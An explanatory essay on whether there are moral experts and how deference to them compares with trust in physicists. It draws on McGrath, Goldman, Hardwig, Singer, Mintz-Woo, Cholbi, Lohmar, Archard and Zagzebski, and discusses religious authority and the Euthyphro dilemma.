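# Who counts as an expert on ethics, and how trust in moral experts compares with trust in physicists

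## What a moral expert would be, and what it means to take a physicist's word

A moral expert would be someone who judges right and wrong more reliably than most people do. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone fits that description and whether other people should take such a person's word. The dispute belongs partly to ethics and partly to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. It also belongs to the theory of knowledge, because people learn nearly everything they know about the wider world from others. Philosophers usually compare trust in moral experts with trust in natural scientists. Most people believe what physicists report about the universe without checking it, and see nothing wrong with doing so.

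In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath compared two cases. In the first, a physicist tells a lecture audience that there is no such thing as "up", and a listener believes it even though there certainly seems to be an up. In the second, a student falls asleep in a lecture by Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher (utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being). The student wakes to hear Singer say that people owe as much to distant strangers as to those close to them, and writes this down as something learned in class, with no idea what the argument was.

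Both listeners now believe something that goes against appearances because a specialist said so, but only the student looks foolish. If a friend asks why the student no longer thinks that parents owe more to their own children than to children on the other side of the world, the student can only answer that the lecturer said so. That sounds like an admission that the student has not really formed a view.

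McGrath pointed out that some deference about plain facts looks just as strange. If two people are looking out of the same window, it would be odd for one to take the other's word about the weather. It would also be odd to defer to someone about a simple sum, or for a mathematician to defer to a colleague no better than herself. In these cases the person could answer the question unaided, whereas hardly anyone in the physics audience is competent to judge whether there is an up. So the student's belief probably seems odd partly because we assume that any normal adult is competent to judge what people owe one another. Believers in moral expertise have to deny that assumption, or at least qualify it.

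The pair is not perfectly matched, though. Physicists agree that there is no absolute up, while plenty of philosophers reject Singer's conclusion, so perhaps what looks bad is settling a live controversy on one person's word. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, considered this explanation with the help of a man named Dave, who takes a woman named Dana's word for various things. When Dave takes her word that capital punishment deters crime, or that God exists, he does look credulous, and neither of those is a moral claim. But he also looks odd taking her word that torturing babies is wrong, which is not controversial at all. Controversy can't be the whole story, then. (The torture example is less telling than it might be, since it resembles the simple sum: anyone ought to know the answer already.)

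This literature uses "the asymmetry" to mean that deferring to others seems odd on moral questions but not on scientific ones. Some philosophers doubt that there is much to explain. According to McGrath's *Skepticism about pure moral deference*, Sliwa argued in 2012 that the oddness comes from badly chosen cases, and Williamson in 2025 attributed it to a parochial preference for autonomy.

### Deference, pure and impure

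In philosophy, testimony is anyone's assertion that something is true. Moral testimony is an assertion that an act or practice is right or wrong, which the speaker intends others to believe. Deference is adopting another person's view because that person holds it. On McGrath's account, a visitor without a map who asks the way to the stadium and believes the answer is deferring. Someone who asks whether eating meat is wrong and infers the answer from the other person's expression is also deferring. A student who follows Singer's argument and finds it convincing is not deferring, even though the resulting belief is the same. Someone who obeys an order while privately thinking it mistaken is not deferring either.

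McGrath divides moral deference into impure and pure. Suppose a history professor tells a class which of the Nazis was the worst, because of the crimes he committed. Students who write this down have accepted a moral claim on trust, but their deference is impure because they are trusting the professor's knowledge of who did what. Now suppose a husband has gone through all the available information about factory farming and thinks that using animals for food is fine. His wife, with the same information, tells him it is immoral. He stops eating meat, and when people ask why, he says his wife told him it was wrong. This is pure deference, and it makes most people uneasy, though nobody would find it odd if the same man turned left at a junction because his wife has the better sense of direction.

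Moral deference can also be sensible when bias, exhaustion or drink impairs one's own judgement, even if the other person has no better information. In one of Davia and Palmira's examples, a teacher has to grade a paper by Kevin, who has disrupted the class all semester. The teacher knows that the grade should reflect the paper's merit but fears that annoyance will make it too harsh, so he asks a colleague what the paper deserves and gives that grade. Pure moral deference means deferring on a moral question when the other person has no better non-moral information and nothing is impairing one's own judgement. Philosophers argue almost entirely about pure cases, but clear ones are rare in ordinary life, since a person who seems to have good moral judgement often knows more of the relevant facts as well.

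### What makes someone an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defined an expert in a field as someone who holds more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also hold a substantial number of true beliefs, because someone could know slightly more than most people and still know very little. Goldman admitted that this threshold is vague. The expert must also be able to use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly. A person can have a reputation for expertise without being an expert. Goldman also allowed a weaker sense of the word, for people who know a field's evidence and arguments thoroughly but may be wrong about its main questions.

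By this definition, a moral expert would hold many true moral beliefs, far more than most people do, and would also correctly judge new cases, such as a medical procedure invented after the expert's training.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, had taken a different view. He defined an expert as someone who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry, whether or not the resulting views are true. He argued that if truth is the test, even the experts often cannot tell who the experts are, whereas one can usually find out who has carried out such an inquiry. But he added that the inquiry makes error less likely only where it is needed to answer the question and actually helps to answer it.

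The two definitions pick out much the same people in physics, but they may not in ethics. A professor who has spent thirty years studying what the rich owe the poor has conducted a long inquiry, but nobody can show that she meets Goldman's definition without first settling some of the questions she works on. Hardwig also limited his discussion to claims for which there is evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether there is evidence for moral claims.

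Some philosophers would look for moral expertise in conduct. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce contrast the expert as an authority, who knows more about morals than most people, with the expert as a skilled agent, who behaves better than most people but may be unable to explain how. They think there is room for both, because a person can have one kind of competence and lack the other. Physics has no counterpart to expertise in conduct, so the way a physicist lives doesn't make people doubt his or her account of gravity.

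### What a layperson relies on in believing a physicist

A layperson, someone without specialist training in the field, has almost none of the physicist's evidence. Hardwig thought it normal and perfectly rational to be in this position. He believed that relativity was correct but could not read the books and articles that support it, and after struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he suspected he might never be able to. He did have good reason to think that physicists had good reasons. This kind of reason is about the physicist's competence, not directly about space and time. When one person relies on another, who may rely on someone else in turn, the chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the actual evidence.

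Physicists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 99-author paper from 1983 on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that making the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data, and five groups in different places went through more than two million pictures to find 47 charm events. Hardwig noted that many co-authors on a paper like this will not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if their result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

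Hardwig concluded from this that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knower in such cases is the whole community rather than any one member. He was more certain that checking everything personally is a bad policy, because anyone who tried would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who defers to experts.

A division of labour like this deserves trust only if bad work tends to come to light. Training helps, and Goldman treats degrees and professional licences as signs that established people in the field have found the holder competent in its methods and basic facts. Mutual criticism also helps. Scientists don't repeat most of their colleagues' experiments, as Hardwig observed, but they do repeat one that is important and looks suspicious. They can also test a biased colleague's argument, where a layperson could only accept or reject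 it. But both safeguards consist of insiders judging insiders, so a field without real expertise, such as astrology, could have them too.

It matters, then, that outsiders can see some of the results. McGrath, in her conversation with Pierson and Gibert, gives the example of weather forecasting. A person who knows no meteorology can find out which of two forecasters is better by comparing their forecasts with the weather. This is an independent check, a way to test an expert's claims without having the expert's knowledge. Laypeople cannot check the lifetime of a charmed particle this way, but they can see whether lasers and spacecraft work, and it seems reasonable to extend some of the resulting trust to the parts of physics that only physicists can see. Hardwig nevertheless described the layperson's trust as blind. Goldman thought this too strong, since a person who lacks an expert's reasons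 can still have grounds for thinking one expert better than another, and he listed several kinds, including track records and signs of bias.

It is unclear how much of this applies to moral philosophers such as Singer. They have long training and criticise one another freely, but McGrath could find nothing in ethics that clearly provides the kind of check that looking at the weather provides on a forecast. Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, reaches different conclusions from Singer, and listeners have to use their own moral judgement to decide which of the two is more reliable. Ethics also seems to require less division of labour than physics. The argument that the student missed fitted into a lecture, and a student who had stayed awake could have assessed it, perhaps badly, without special equipment such as a particle accelerator.

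### Moral facts and the views that deny them

Goldman's definition applies to morals only if there are moral truths for an expert to know. A moral fact is whatever makes a moral claim true, if anything does. Moral realists think some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels, so slavery would have been wrong even if everybody had approved of it. Subjectivists and relativists think moral claims can be true, but only relative to a person's values or a culture's code. Expressivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs about facts. In A. J. Ayer's early version, calling abortion wrong amounts to booing it, while later expressivists think it expresses something like a plan. Error theorists think moral claims purport to state facts, but that there are no such facts. Constructivists such as Korsgaard think there are correct moral answers, and that practical reasoning,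 properly carried out, makes them correct.

*Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) distinguishes semantic, ontological, metaphysical and normative versions of realism, so a philosopher may be a realist in one respect and not in another. These positions also don't correspond neatly to beliefs about experts. Realism gives experts something to discover, which is why McGrath has treated the oddness of moral deference as a puzzle for realists. But she told Pierson and Gibert that one person might also carry out a constructivist's procedure better than another.

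### Whether there are experts, who they are, and whether to defer

People who argue about moral experts often treat three questions as one, though the answers can differ: whether moral experts exist, whether anyone can recognise them, and whether it is acceptable to defer to them.

Experts could exist but be impossible to identify. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender, and Hardwig accepted that laypeople cannot rationally defer to experts if they have no way of finding out who the experts are. Even if a person found a moral expert, deferring might be regrettable, for example because people ought to have their own reasons for their moral views. It can also be reasonable to defer where nobody is an expert. Hardwig would believe a service-station attendant who told him his oil was fine, but he wouldn't call the attendant an expert.

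McGrath (2023) similarly argues, in a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, that the fact that someone else holds a moral view can sometimes be a good reason to adopt it, even when neither person has more non-moral information. She considers this compatible with scepticism about "full-blooded" moral experts, whom people typically have no independent basis for identifying.

Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than four thousand philosophers from almost a hundred countries, in which a vast majority said that moral expertise exists but disagreed about what a moral expert is. Philosophers are among the leading candidates for moral experts, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the result.

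At various times people have treated priests, elders, gurus and shamans as moral experts. There are four main answers to who has authority on morals: moral philosophers, religious traditions and their teachers, people with practical experience of hard decisions, and nobody. Defenders of these answers disagree chiefly about whether a layperson can tell who the experts are, whether the supposed experts agree with one another as physicists largely do, whether training improves moral judgement, and whether there is something wrong with deferring on morals even to someone you know has good judgement.

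## The case for moral philosophers

Moral philosophers study right and wrong for a living, so they are obvious candidates for moral experts. Yet in the mid-twentieth century, some of Britain's best-known philosophers denied that moral philosophers had such expertise. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1940), in *Conscience and Conscientious Action*, wrote that giving people moral instructions was "no part of the professional business of moral philosophers". He thought philosophers had no special information about right and wrong, and that clergymen, politicians and newspaper editorial writers were already exhorting people.

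A. J. Ayer held a similar view in a 1949 essay, which Peter Singer quotes at length in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015). Ayer, an expressivist, thought that a moral philosopher's job was to explain what people are doing when they make moral judgements, not to suggest which ones they should make. He concluded that all moral theories are "neutral as regards actual conduct" and that it is a mistake to look to moral philosophers for guidance.

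Singer had first attacked both men in 1972, and in the 2015 lecture he admitted that he had partly misread Broad. He had taken at face value Broad's remark that clergymen and the rest did their exhorting "so adequately". He now thought it must be ironic, because Broad was a homosexual who in 1958 signed a public letter against the law on homosexual acts, a reform that few clergymen supported. (Broad's list actually ends with "wireless loudspeakers", which Singer's quotation leaves out and which makes the joke hard to miss.)

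Singer had also left out Broad's next sentence, which said that moral philosophers should analyse people's moral beliefs, clear up confusions in them and find out whether they fit together in a coherent system. Singer pointed out that much of his own work does this, but he also found evidence for his original reading. Ten years earlier, Broad had written that ethical theory is about as much help in acting rightly as the mathematics of a golf ball's flight is in playing golf. When an editor later asked him for an essay on philosophy and the public good, with nuclear weapons in mind, Broad replied that he had nothing of interest to contribute.

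### Singer's argument and its weak points

In *Moral Experts*, Singer (1972) first responded to Gilbert Ryle's argument that knowing right from wrong involves caring about the difference, and so isn't really a kind of knowledge. Ryle said that a person can stop caring about the difference but can't forget it, and that an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer answered that honesty is often simple, but conflicts between honesty and other values are not. For example, if a wealthy man overpays you, caring about doing the right thing does not settle whether you should tell him or give the money to famine relief.

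Unless a society's moral code is perfect and undisputed, a good person can't simply follow it and has to think. Singer used the question of eating meat to show what this involves. A person needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, whether a vegetarian diet is healthy, and how giving up meat would affect the world's food supply. They then have to decide which of these facts matter and combine them with a moral view, perhaps by comparing amounts of happiness and suffering or by weighing duties against each other. They also have to watch for bias, since anyone who enjoys meat has a stake in the answer.

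Reaching right, or soundly based, moral conclusions is difficult, and Singer expected people who know moral concepts and arguments, and who have plenty of time, to do it better than others. Moral philosophers have these advantages, so he concluded that "it would be surprising if moral philosophers were not" generally better at it (quoted in Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, 2014).

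That modest claim is fairly persuasive, but some of the advantages are more convincing than others. Philosophers must get the facts about farming or diet from the people who study those subjects. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, adds that few people have time to master many bodies of fact, so most can hope to become moral experts on only a limited number of subjects. And if a philosopher judges better because she has read up on slaughterhouses, anyone who takes her word for that reason is deferring impurely, in McGrath's sense. Broad had earlier written that working out which act would do the most good takes a great deal of non-moral knowledge, whereas people can usually see without any technical skill that an answer would be a lie or would break a promise.

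Skill in argument is a better candidate, though other people have it too. Kai Nielsen, whom Mintz-Woo quotes, could find no technique for handling moral problems that philosophers have and lawyers, novelists and historians lack. Mintz-Woo grants that other people can reason carefully, but thinks it much less controversial that moral philosophers know more about moral theories and how to apply them. A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right, such as utilitarianism. Experiments are needed to find out whether philosophers' training also improves their judgement.

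A clear grasp of moral concepts also helps, as Singer and Broad agree, but it mostly prevents mistakes. Two people can mean the same thing by "suffering" and still disagree about whether a pig's suffering matters as much as a child's.

Mintz-Woo objects to Singer's emphasis on time. If two people get from the same moral starting points to the same conclusion, the one who takes longer is not the greater expert. Skilled cooks and chess players, for example, work faster than beginners. Mintz-Woo thinks Singer has confused something that helps a person acquire expertise with a requirement for having it. The objection seems right about what expertise is, but it does little to weaken Singer's argument, which requires only that people who have had more time are more likely to be right.

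### Strong and weak experts

Singer's phrase "right, or soundly based" covers two different achievements, since a person can reason flawlessly from a false premise and still reach a wrong conclusion. Mintz-Woo bases his account of expertise on this difference, using two terms from logic. An argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Suppose someone argues that it is wrong to kill anything that feels pain, that fish feel pain, and that it is therefore wrong to kill fish. This argument is valid, but to know whether it is sound, one would have to know whether fish feel pain and whether it is wrong to kill anything that does.

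Mintz-Woo defines a strong moral expert as someone who knows the correct moral position, or at least reliably believes it, and can reliably work out what follows from it together with the relevant facts. A weak moral expert knows a range of positions that might be correct and can reliably work out what follows from each. He means roughly the positions that philosophers currently take seriously, including consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which holds that some duties bind us even when breaking them would do more good; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Weak expertise comes in degrees and includes a sense of which implications are new and important.

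Mintz-Woo claims only weak expertise for philosophers. He says a political scientist or a literary critic might hold the correct moral position just as reliably as a philosopher, and that even if one group did better, there would be no generally reliable way to tell which. But he thinks it should not be controversial that philosophers know the leading theories better than other people do.

Singer's defence of his own work also fits weak expertise better than strong. Bertrand Russell regarded his many popular books on moral questions as closer to preaching than to philosophy. Singer replied in 2015 that practical ethics has academic standards, and that teachers grade a student's essay on the quality of the argument, not on whether they agree with the conclusion. A physics student, by contrast, would lose marks for giving the wrong boiling point of water, even with a well-presented argument.

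A merely weak expert in physics would be strange. They could calculate what Newton's and Einstein's theories each imply about the orbit of Mercury but would have no idea which theory was right. People trust physicists partly because physicists can also say which theory fits the observations.

### The shallow pond

Singer's best-known example shows what a weak expert can do. Most people believe that it would be seriously wrong to walk past a small child drowning in a shallow pond, even if the rescue would ruin a very expensive pair of shoes. Most people also believe that it isn't seriously wrong to spend the same amount on themselves when the money could save a child's life in a poor country. Singer argues that these beliefs conflict unless there is a morally important difference between the two children. He has examined several ways to reconcile the beliefs and thinks they all fail.

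The listener can now accept that she ought to give much more to charity. She can instead decide that leaving the child in the pond would not be wrong, which Singer admits is open to her. Or she can keep looking for a difference he has missed, for example that the child in the pond is in front of her and nobody else can help. She can also question the facts behind the argument, some of which come from researchers who are not philosophers. Singer says he based the comparison with a pair of shoes on the information available when he first made it, before researchers had studied the cost of saving a life more thoroughly.

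People trained in ethics have responded differently to Singer's argument. The psychologist Joshua Greene told an audience that when he was an undergraduate at Harvard, his ethics professor assigned the article containing it and said, in effect, that the argument clearly couldn't be right but it was interesting to work out where it went wrong. Chris Croy, a student at a community college in Missouri, read the same article for a class, along with a reply by the philosopher John Arthur. Arthur objected that Singer's reasoning would also oblige people to give away a kidney or an eye whenever this did slightly more good than keeping it, and he expected readers to find this unacceptable. Croy thought about it, drew the opposite conclusion, and donated a kidney to a stranger, which started a chain of donations that let four people receive kidneys.

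Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers should help the public by working out what each moral theory implies and publishing the results, so that readers can compare the theories in the light of their own values. The comparison matters because a theory can look bad in isolation. A repugnant implication may seem a strong reason to reject utilitarianism, for example, until readers learn that the rival theories have the same implication. He argues that people keep their autonomy because philosophers explain what the theories imply but don't supply the values used to judge them. This approach requires philosophers to write intelligibly and publish outside journals that charge for access, and it will reach only people who are interested.

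A listener who follows the argument about the pond and makes up her own mind is not deferring to Singer on a moral question. If she takes his word that the beliefs are inconsistent, she is deferring on a question of logic, which is no more troubling than taking a mathematician's word for a theorem. Weak expertise therefore avoids the puzzle about moral deference, but only by leaving out what people usually want from an expert. A patient who asks her doctor whether to have an operation wants an answer, not a list of what various theories of medicine would recommend. Rosalind Hursthouse, whom Mintz-Woo cites, thought it plainly absurd to seek moral advice from someone who says he is unsure which moral theory is true.

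### Whether an expert has to know the right theory

Cholbi (2018) sets a stricter standard in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*. He takes experts to be people whose word on their subject others ought to trust, and argues that a moral expert has to know the correct moral theory, whichever that is. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, the expert has to be a utilitarian and give utilitarian reasons for her advice.

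Dien Ho argued in 2016 that a field can have experts even if its theories conflict. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet no one concludes that there are no expert physicists. Cholbi replies that rival scientific theories don't undermine expertise when they predict the same observations. In ethics, the equivalent of an observation is a judgement about a case, for instance that a doctor may hasten the death of a terminally ill patient who asks for it. People often consult a moral expert because they can't agree on judgements like that. Cholbi adds that a scientific theory may be acceptable just because its predictions come true, whereas a moral theory is supposed to explain why the doctor's act is permissible, so an expert without the theory would lack the reasons for that judgement.

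His point about disputed cases seems right, and it is a real difference from physics. It is less clear that an expert must know the explanation. People can tell that milk has gone off without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, most people have never studied moral philosophy, but Cholbi himself says nearly everyone knows there is a moral presumption against deceiving people and in favour of keeping promises.

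Cholbi answers that people turn to experts when this ordinary ability has failed them, and that they then need reasons as well as a verdict. Without reasons, they also have little basis for deciding whether to trust the expert. He illustrates this with particularism, Jonathan Dancy's view that moral knowledge does not consist of general principles. A particularist might judge every case correctly, but she couldn't justify her verdicts by citing principles, and people who came to her for advice would not know how much to trust it.

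Cholbi takes no position on whether anyone meets his standard. If he is right about the standard, most moral philosophers can't meet it, because they are divided among theories that contradict one another.

### Better judges than we are now

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, defends the bolder claim that moral philosophers are significantly more reliable than the average person about what is right and wrong. He suspects that people resist this idea because they dislike the thought of submitting to someone else's judgement. So he begins with our future selves, whose judgement nobody minds submitting to.

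Suppose someone is seriously considering whether she ought to become a vegetarian. Before deciding, she will look up the relevant facts, think about similar cases, ask herself whether she is biased and talk to people whose judgement she respects. She does this because she expects it to help her judge better. If she is right, her future self will be a better judge of the question than she is now, and there is no obvious reason why a different person couldn't be a better judge too.

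Lohmar then imagines turning an average person into a moral philosopher in stages. She is wondering how much she ought to give to charity. She already knows as much as philosophers do about which charities exist and how effective they are, so any improvement in her judgement can't come from better facts. First he gives her time to think, including some of the best hours of her week. She makes progress, but finds it increasingly hard to think of anything new. Next he gives her the literature and the skill to assess it, so she reads about Singer's pond, the criticisms of it, and an argument that giving is less demanding than people think. Finally he gives her colleagues with the same training, who raise objections until she has a view that withstands them. Lohmar finds it highly plausible that she is now much more reliable than when she started. He concludes that moral philosophers, who have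 the same advantages, must also be more reliable than the average person.

She is surely less likely to have overlooked an important consideration or to contradict herself. It is harder to say whether she is nearer the truth, because her new confidence might only mean that she has become better at defending what she was already inclined to believe. Lohmar accepts that philosophers have biases, but he doubts that they have special biases strong enough to cancel out this work, and he expects colleagues' criticism to counteract their tendency to favour their own opinions. That expectation is reasonable where the colleagues don't share the bias. A bigger problem is that real philosophers have gone through the whole process and reached incompatible views about charity.

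The argument also works only if ordinary people are fairly good moral judges, since being better than most people isn't enough to make someone an expert on Goldman's definition. Lohmar thinks they are. He says most people are helpless with questions in quantum physics but do at least somewhat better than chance on moral questions. This helps his case, though it also suggests that the gap between expert and layperson is smaller in ethics than in physics. He doesn't claim that moral philosophers are as reliable as doctors or engineers, or that people must adopt their views. But he thinks a person who finds that moral experts disagree with her should at least think again.

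### The objection from common-sense morality

In 2011, David Archard gave a different reason for doubting that philosophers are moral experts. As Priaulx and colleagues report his argument, experts command knowledge that other people do not, but moral philosophers all accept some version of common-sense morality, the maxims that ordinary people know and use every day. If philosophers build on what everyone already knows, he argued, they can't claim to command it better than everyone else. According to Lohmar, Archard didn't think that disagreement among philosophers, or doubts about whether morality is objective, made a strong case against expertise.

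Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejected this argument and said that other people should follow moral philosophers' advice. Priaulx and colleagues could find nobody else who claimed so much authority for philosophers, and they note that Gordon admitted giving no specific argument for it. In a later talk, *On Moral Experts*, he claimed more cautiously that some moral philosophers can count as experts.

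Archard's premise may well be true, but his conclusion does not follow from it. Everyone can count, yet mathematicians know things about numbers that most people never will. The pond example begins with a belief that nearly everyone shares and ends with a conclusion that most people find shocking, so common-sense morality evidently has implications that most people have not noticed. Archard still wants philosophers to coach other people to see for themselves why one judgement is better than another. Priaulx and colleagues think that he and Singer therefore disagree about little of substance, and that he resists the word "expert" because he takes it to imply absolute authority. They prefer to say that nearly everyone has some moral expertise and that philosophers are specialists among them.

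Archard's objection does point to a difference between ethics and physics. Physicists also began with what everyone could see, but particle accelerators and telescopes now give them evidence that nobody else has. Philosophers have to test their theories against moral intuitions, the immediate judgements people make about cases, and laypeople have those too. For this reason Bernward Gesang, who thinks philosophers' moral judgements are more likely to be right than other people's, calls them only "semi-experts". Priaulx and colleagues report that he accepts that ordinary people with different intuitions can criticise a philosopher's judgement, and that a philosopher, unlike a physicist, can't flatly tell people that their opinion is false.

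### What philosophers believe about their own expertise

Archard wrote that moral philosophers are on the whole sceptical about claims that they have moral expertise. But in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, the survey that Bina and colleagues cite, the vast majority of the 4,087 respondents, from 96 countries, believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. They widely agreed that philosophers are better than others at analysing moral questions. They were more divided about whether philosophers are also better at judging them, but most thought that philosophers are better at both and that the two abilities commonly go together, which is a stronger claim for their profession than Mintz-Woo makes.

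Among the philosophers surveyed, those who work in moral philosophy or advise public bodies tended to rate philosophers' moral judgement more highly, while those in the analytic tradition tended to be sceptical. In the Leiter Reports blog post *An empirical study of philosophers’ views about “moral expertise”* (2021), Brian Leiter remarked that moral philosophers seem prone to "rather self-serving assessments". They might instead know their own field better than other philosophers do. The survey can't settle this because it recorded opinions about expertise and did not test anyone's judgement.

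Some philosophers may doubt moral expertise because of their political values. *Liberal-democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise* (2023), which used the same sample, found that philosophers were more sceptical about moral expertise in societies that give more support to liberal-democratic values. It suggests that some philosophers believe nobody should have special moral authority in a democracy and infer that nobody has special moral knowledge. That would be a bad inference, but a correlation across societies is weak evidence that any particular philosopher makes it.

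Philosophers who advise others in person may also be more guarded than the survey suggests. In interviews for *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, committee members generally agreed that they were not in a position to tell their colleagues what was right or how to solve an ethical problem. They seldom called themselves experts, even when the interviewer did, and preferred to talk about competencies that a philosopher can contribute. They disagreed about whether only philosophers have these competencies or a theologian might do just as well.

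## The case for religious traditions and their teachers

A theologian on an ethics committee may offer much the same skills as a philosopher, but religious traditions usually claim that their teachers have more than skill in argument. People ask a rabbi or a priest what they ought to do, and they expect an answer they can act on. In Mintz-Woo's terms, a religion that gives such answers claims that its teachers have strong expertise, or at least that they are in touch with someone who does.

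The case for trusting religious teachers on ethics can rest on revelation, long experience or a way of life. Believers in revelation think God has told people some of what is right and wrong, and that teachers preserve and interpret the message. People who don't believe in God can still accept the argument from experience. A community that has raised children, settled quarrels and cared for the dying under the same rules for two thousand years has probably learned things nobody could work out in one lifetime, though customs also survive because they suit powerful people. Some believers trust those who live under a discipline of prayer, fasting or meditation, because the discipline is supposed to weaken greed and vanity, which distort moral judgement.

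These grounds don't always favour the same person. A scholar may know the sacred texts thoroughly and still be greedy and vain, while a holy person may hold no office and be unable to explain why she acts as she does.

### Whether God knows moral facts or makes them

Plato's *Euthyphro* takes place outside a court in Athens, where a man named Euthyphro has come to prosecute his own father for murder. One of the family's labourers had killed a slave in a drunken rage. The father tied the labourer up, threw him into a ditch and sent a messenger to ask a religious adviser what to do, but the labourer died of hunger and cold before the messenger returned. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious to prosecute one's father. Euthyphro, who considers himself an expert on piety, is sure they are wrong.

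When Socrates asks Euthyphro what holiness is, Euthyphro eventually answers that it is what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love holy things because they are holy, or whether things are holy because the gods love them. Euthyphro agrees that the gods love them because they are holy, and Socrates concludes that being holy and being dear to the gods are different things.

Philosophers now usually ask this question about one God and about right and wrong. Suppose God forbids lying because lying is wrong. Then God knows the moral facts but doesn't make them, just as a perfect physicist would know the laws of nature without making them. A prophet who passes on what God has said is like a journalist who reports what that physicist knows. But other people could also find out, by reason or experience, that lying is wrong.

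Suppose instead that lying is wrong because God forbids it. Most philosophers call this divine command theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) uses a broader name because some defenders think that God's will is what matters, whether or not he issues a command. On this view a religious teacher is more like a lawyer than a scientist, because he has to know what the lawgiver enacted and needs his own moral judgement mainly to interpret it. A philosopher who ignores revelation has no good way to learn what is right or wrong, unless God has also made his will known through reason or conscience, as many believers think.

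*Euthyphro Dilemma* describes a restricted theory, due to Robert Adams, on which God's commands create obligations but don't explain what goodness is. On this theory, God is good by nature, before commanding anything, and only the commands of a loving God create obligations. A command to be cruel for its own sake would therefore create none, which addresses the familiar objection that if God's commands make acts right, cruelty would have been a duty if God had commanded it. The theory also gives listeners some protection against bad teachers. If a preacher announces that God wants children to suffer, they can reasonably infer that the preacher is wrong about God, though they have to rely on their own idea of what a loving God would want.

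On any of these views, someone still has to show that a message came from God and that people have passed it on accurately. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Linda Zagzebski, an American philosopher and a Catholic, outlines three models of revelation. In the simplest, witnesses to an original experience tell others, who pass it on, and nobody later in the chain has better grounds for belief than the original witnesses. In another, believers keep having such experiences themselves. In her "high point" model, which is how she understands Catholic tradition, a community gathers its oral and written traditions into an interpreted whole that later generations preserve and apply.

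John Schwenkler has answered that real chains of testimony are more reliable than the simple model suggests, because traditions have many chains and people who check and supervise them. This is a fair point, and it resembles what Hardwig said about physicists relying on each other. But nobody can repeat the events at Sinai the way another laboratory can repeat an experiment whose result looks suspicious.

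### Zagzebski's argument for belief on authority

Zagzebski's main argument is that people who value thinking for themselves are already committed to accepting some beliefs on authority, including moral and religious ones. The argument doesn't assume that any revelation is genuine.

She starts with trust in oneself. We can't show that our memory and senses are reliable without using them, so we have to trust our own faculties without proof. Other people have similar faculties, so it would be inconsistent to trust ours and not theirs. Someone else's belief therefore gives us a reason to believe the same thing, though other reasons may easily outweigh it. Some people are also better placed than we are to get a particular question right, and they can be authorities for us.

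Zagzebski adapts the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority to belief. According to Raz, the normal way to justify someone's authority over me is to show that I will do better at acting on the reasons I already have if I follow their directives than if I rely on my own judgement. For Zagzebski, someone's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to get the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out myself. By "conscientiously" she means using one's faculties as well as one can to reach the truth.

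Zagzebski thinks that when someone passes this test, that person's belief should replace my own reasons and not merely be added to them. She calls this pre-emption, again following Raz, who illustrated it with a financial adviser. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and the client 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In every hundred questions they will disagree on about 34, with the adviser right on about 27 of these and the client on about 7. Unless the client can tell which 7 they are, she will be right less often if she overrules the adviser.

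Arnon Keren objected that a client who disagrees with the adviser has a third option, which is to suspend judgement and at least avoid believing something false. Zagzebski replied that the adviser can suspend judgement too, and that the client will still do best by believing when the adviser believes and suspending judgement when she does. But Zagzebski accepted that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about having true ones might reasonably suspend judgement more often.

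*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) also objects to pre-emption, the idea that a person should replace all her earlier reasons with the bare fact that an authority believes something. Those reasons seem a lot to give up in ethics, where people want to know why an act is wrong. Zagzebski agrees that nobody can get moral understanding just by taking an authority's word, though others can help a person reach it.

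The argument is strong in that it applies equally to rabbis and physicists, so anyone who rejects it for rabbis has to explain why a person could not reasonably judge that a rabbi is more likely to be right than she is. That judgement is the weak point, because a layperson can see that spacecraft reach their destinations, but it is much less clear how she could check whether a rabbi is right about divorce.

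Zagzebski's second version of the test partly avoids this difficulty. The test is whether a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive my own future reflection than one I work out for myself. She applies the same standard to religious communities. I am justified in accepting my community's authority if I judge that taking part in its life, following its directives and believing its teachings will survive my reflection better than what I would do and believe on my own.

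But a belief might survive a lifetime's reflection and still be false. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), Zagzebski answered that surviving conscientious reflection is the only test anyone has, because nobody can step outside her own mind to compare her beliefs with the world. That may be so, but a physicist's reflection has to take account of instrument readings, which don't depend on what she was brought up to believe. If a religious upbringing has formed both a person's belief and the standards she uses to reflect on it, the belief's survival gives her less reason to think it is true.

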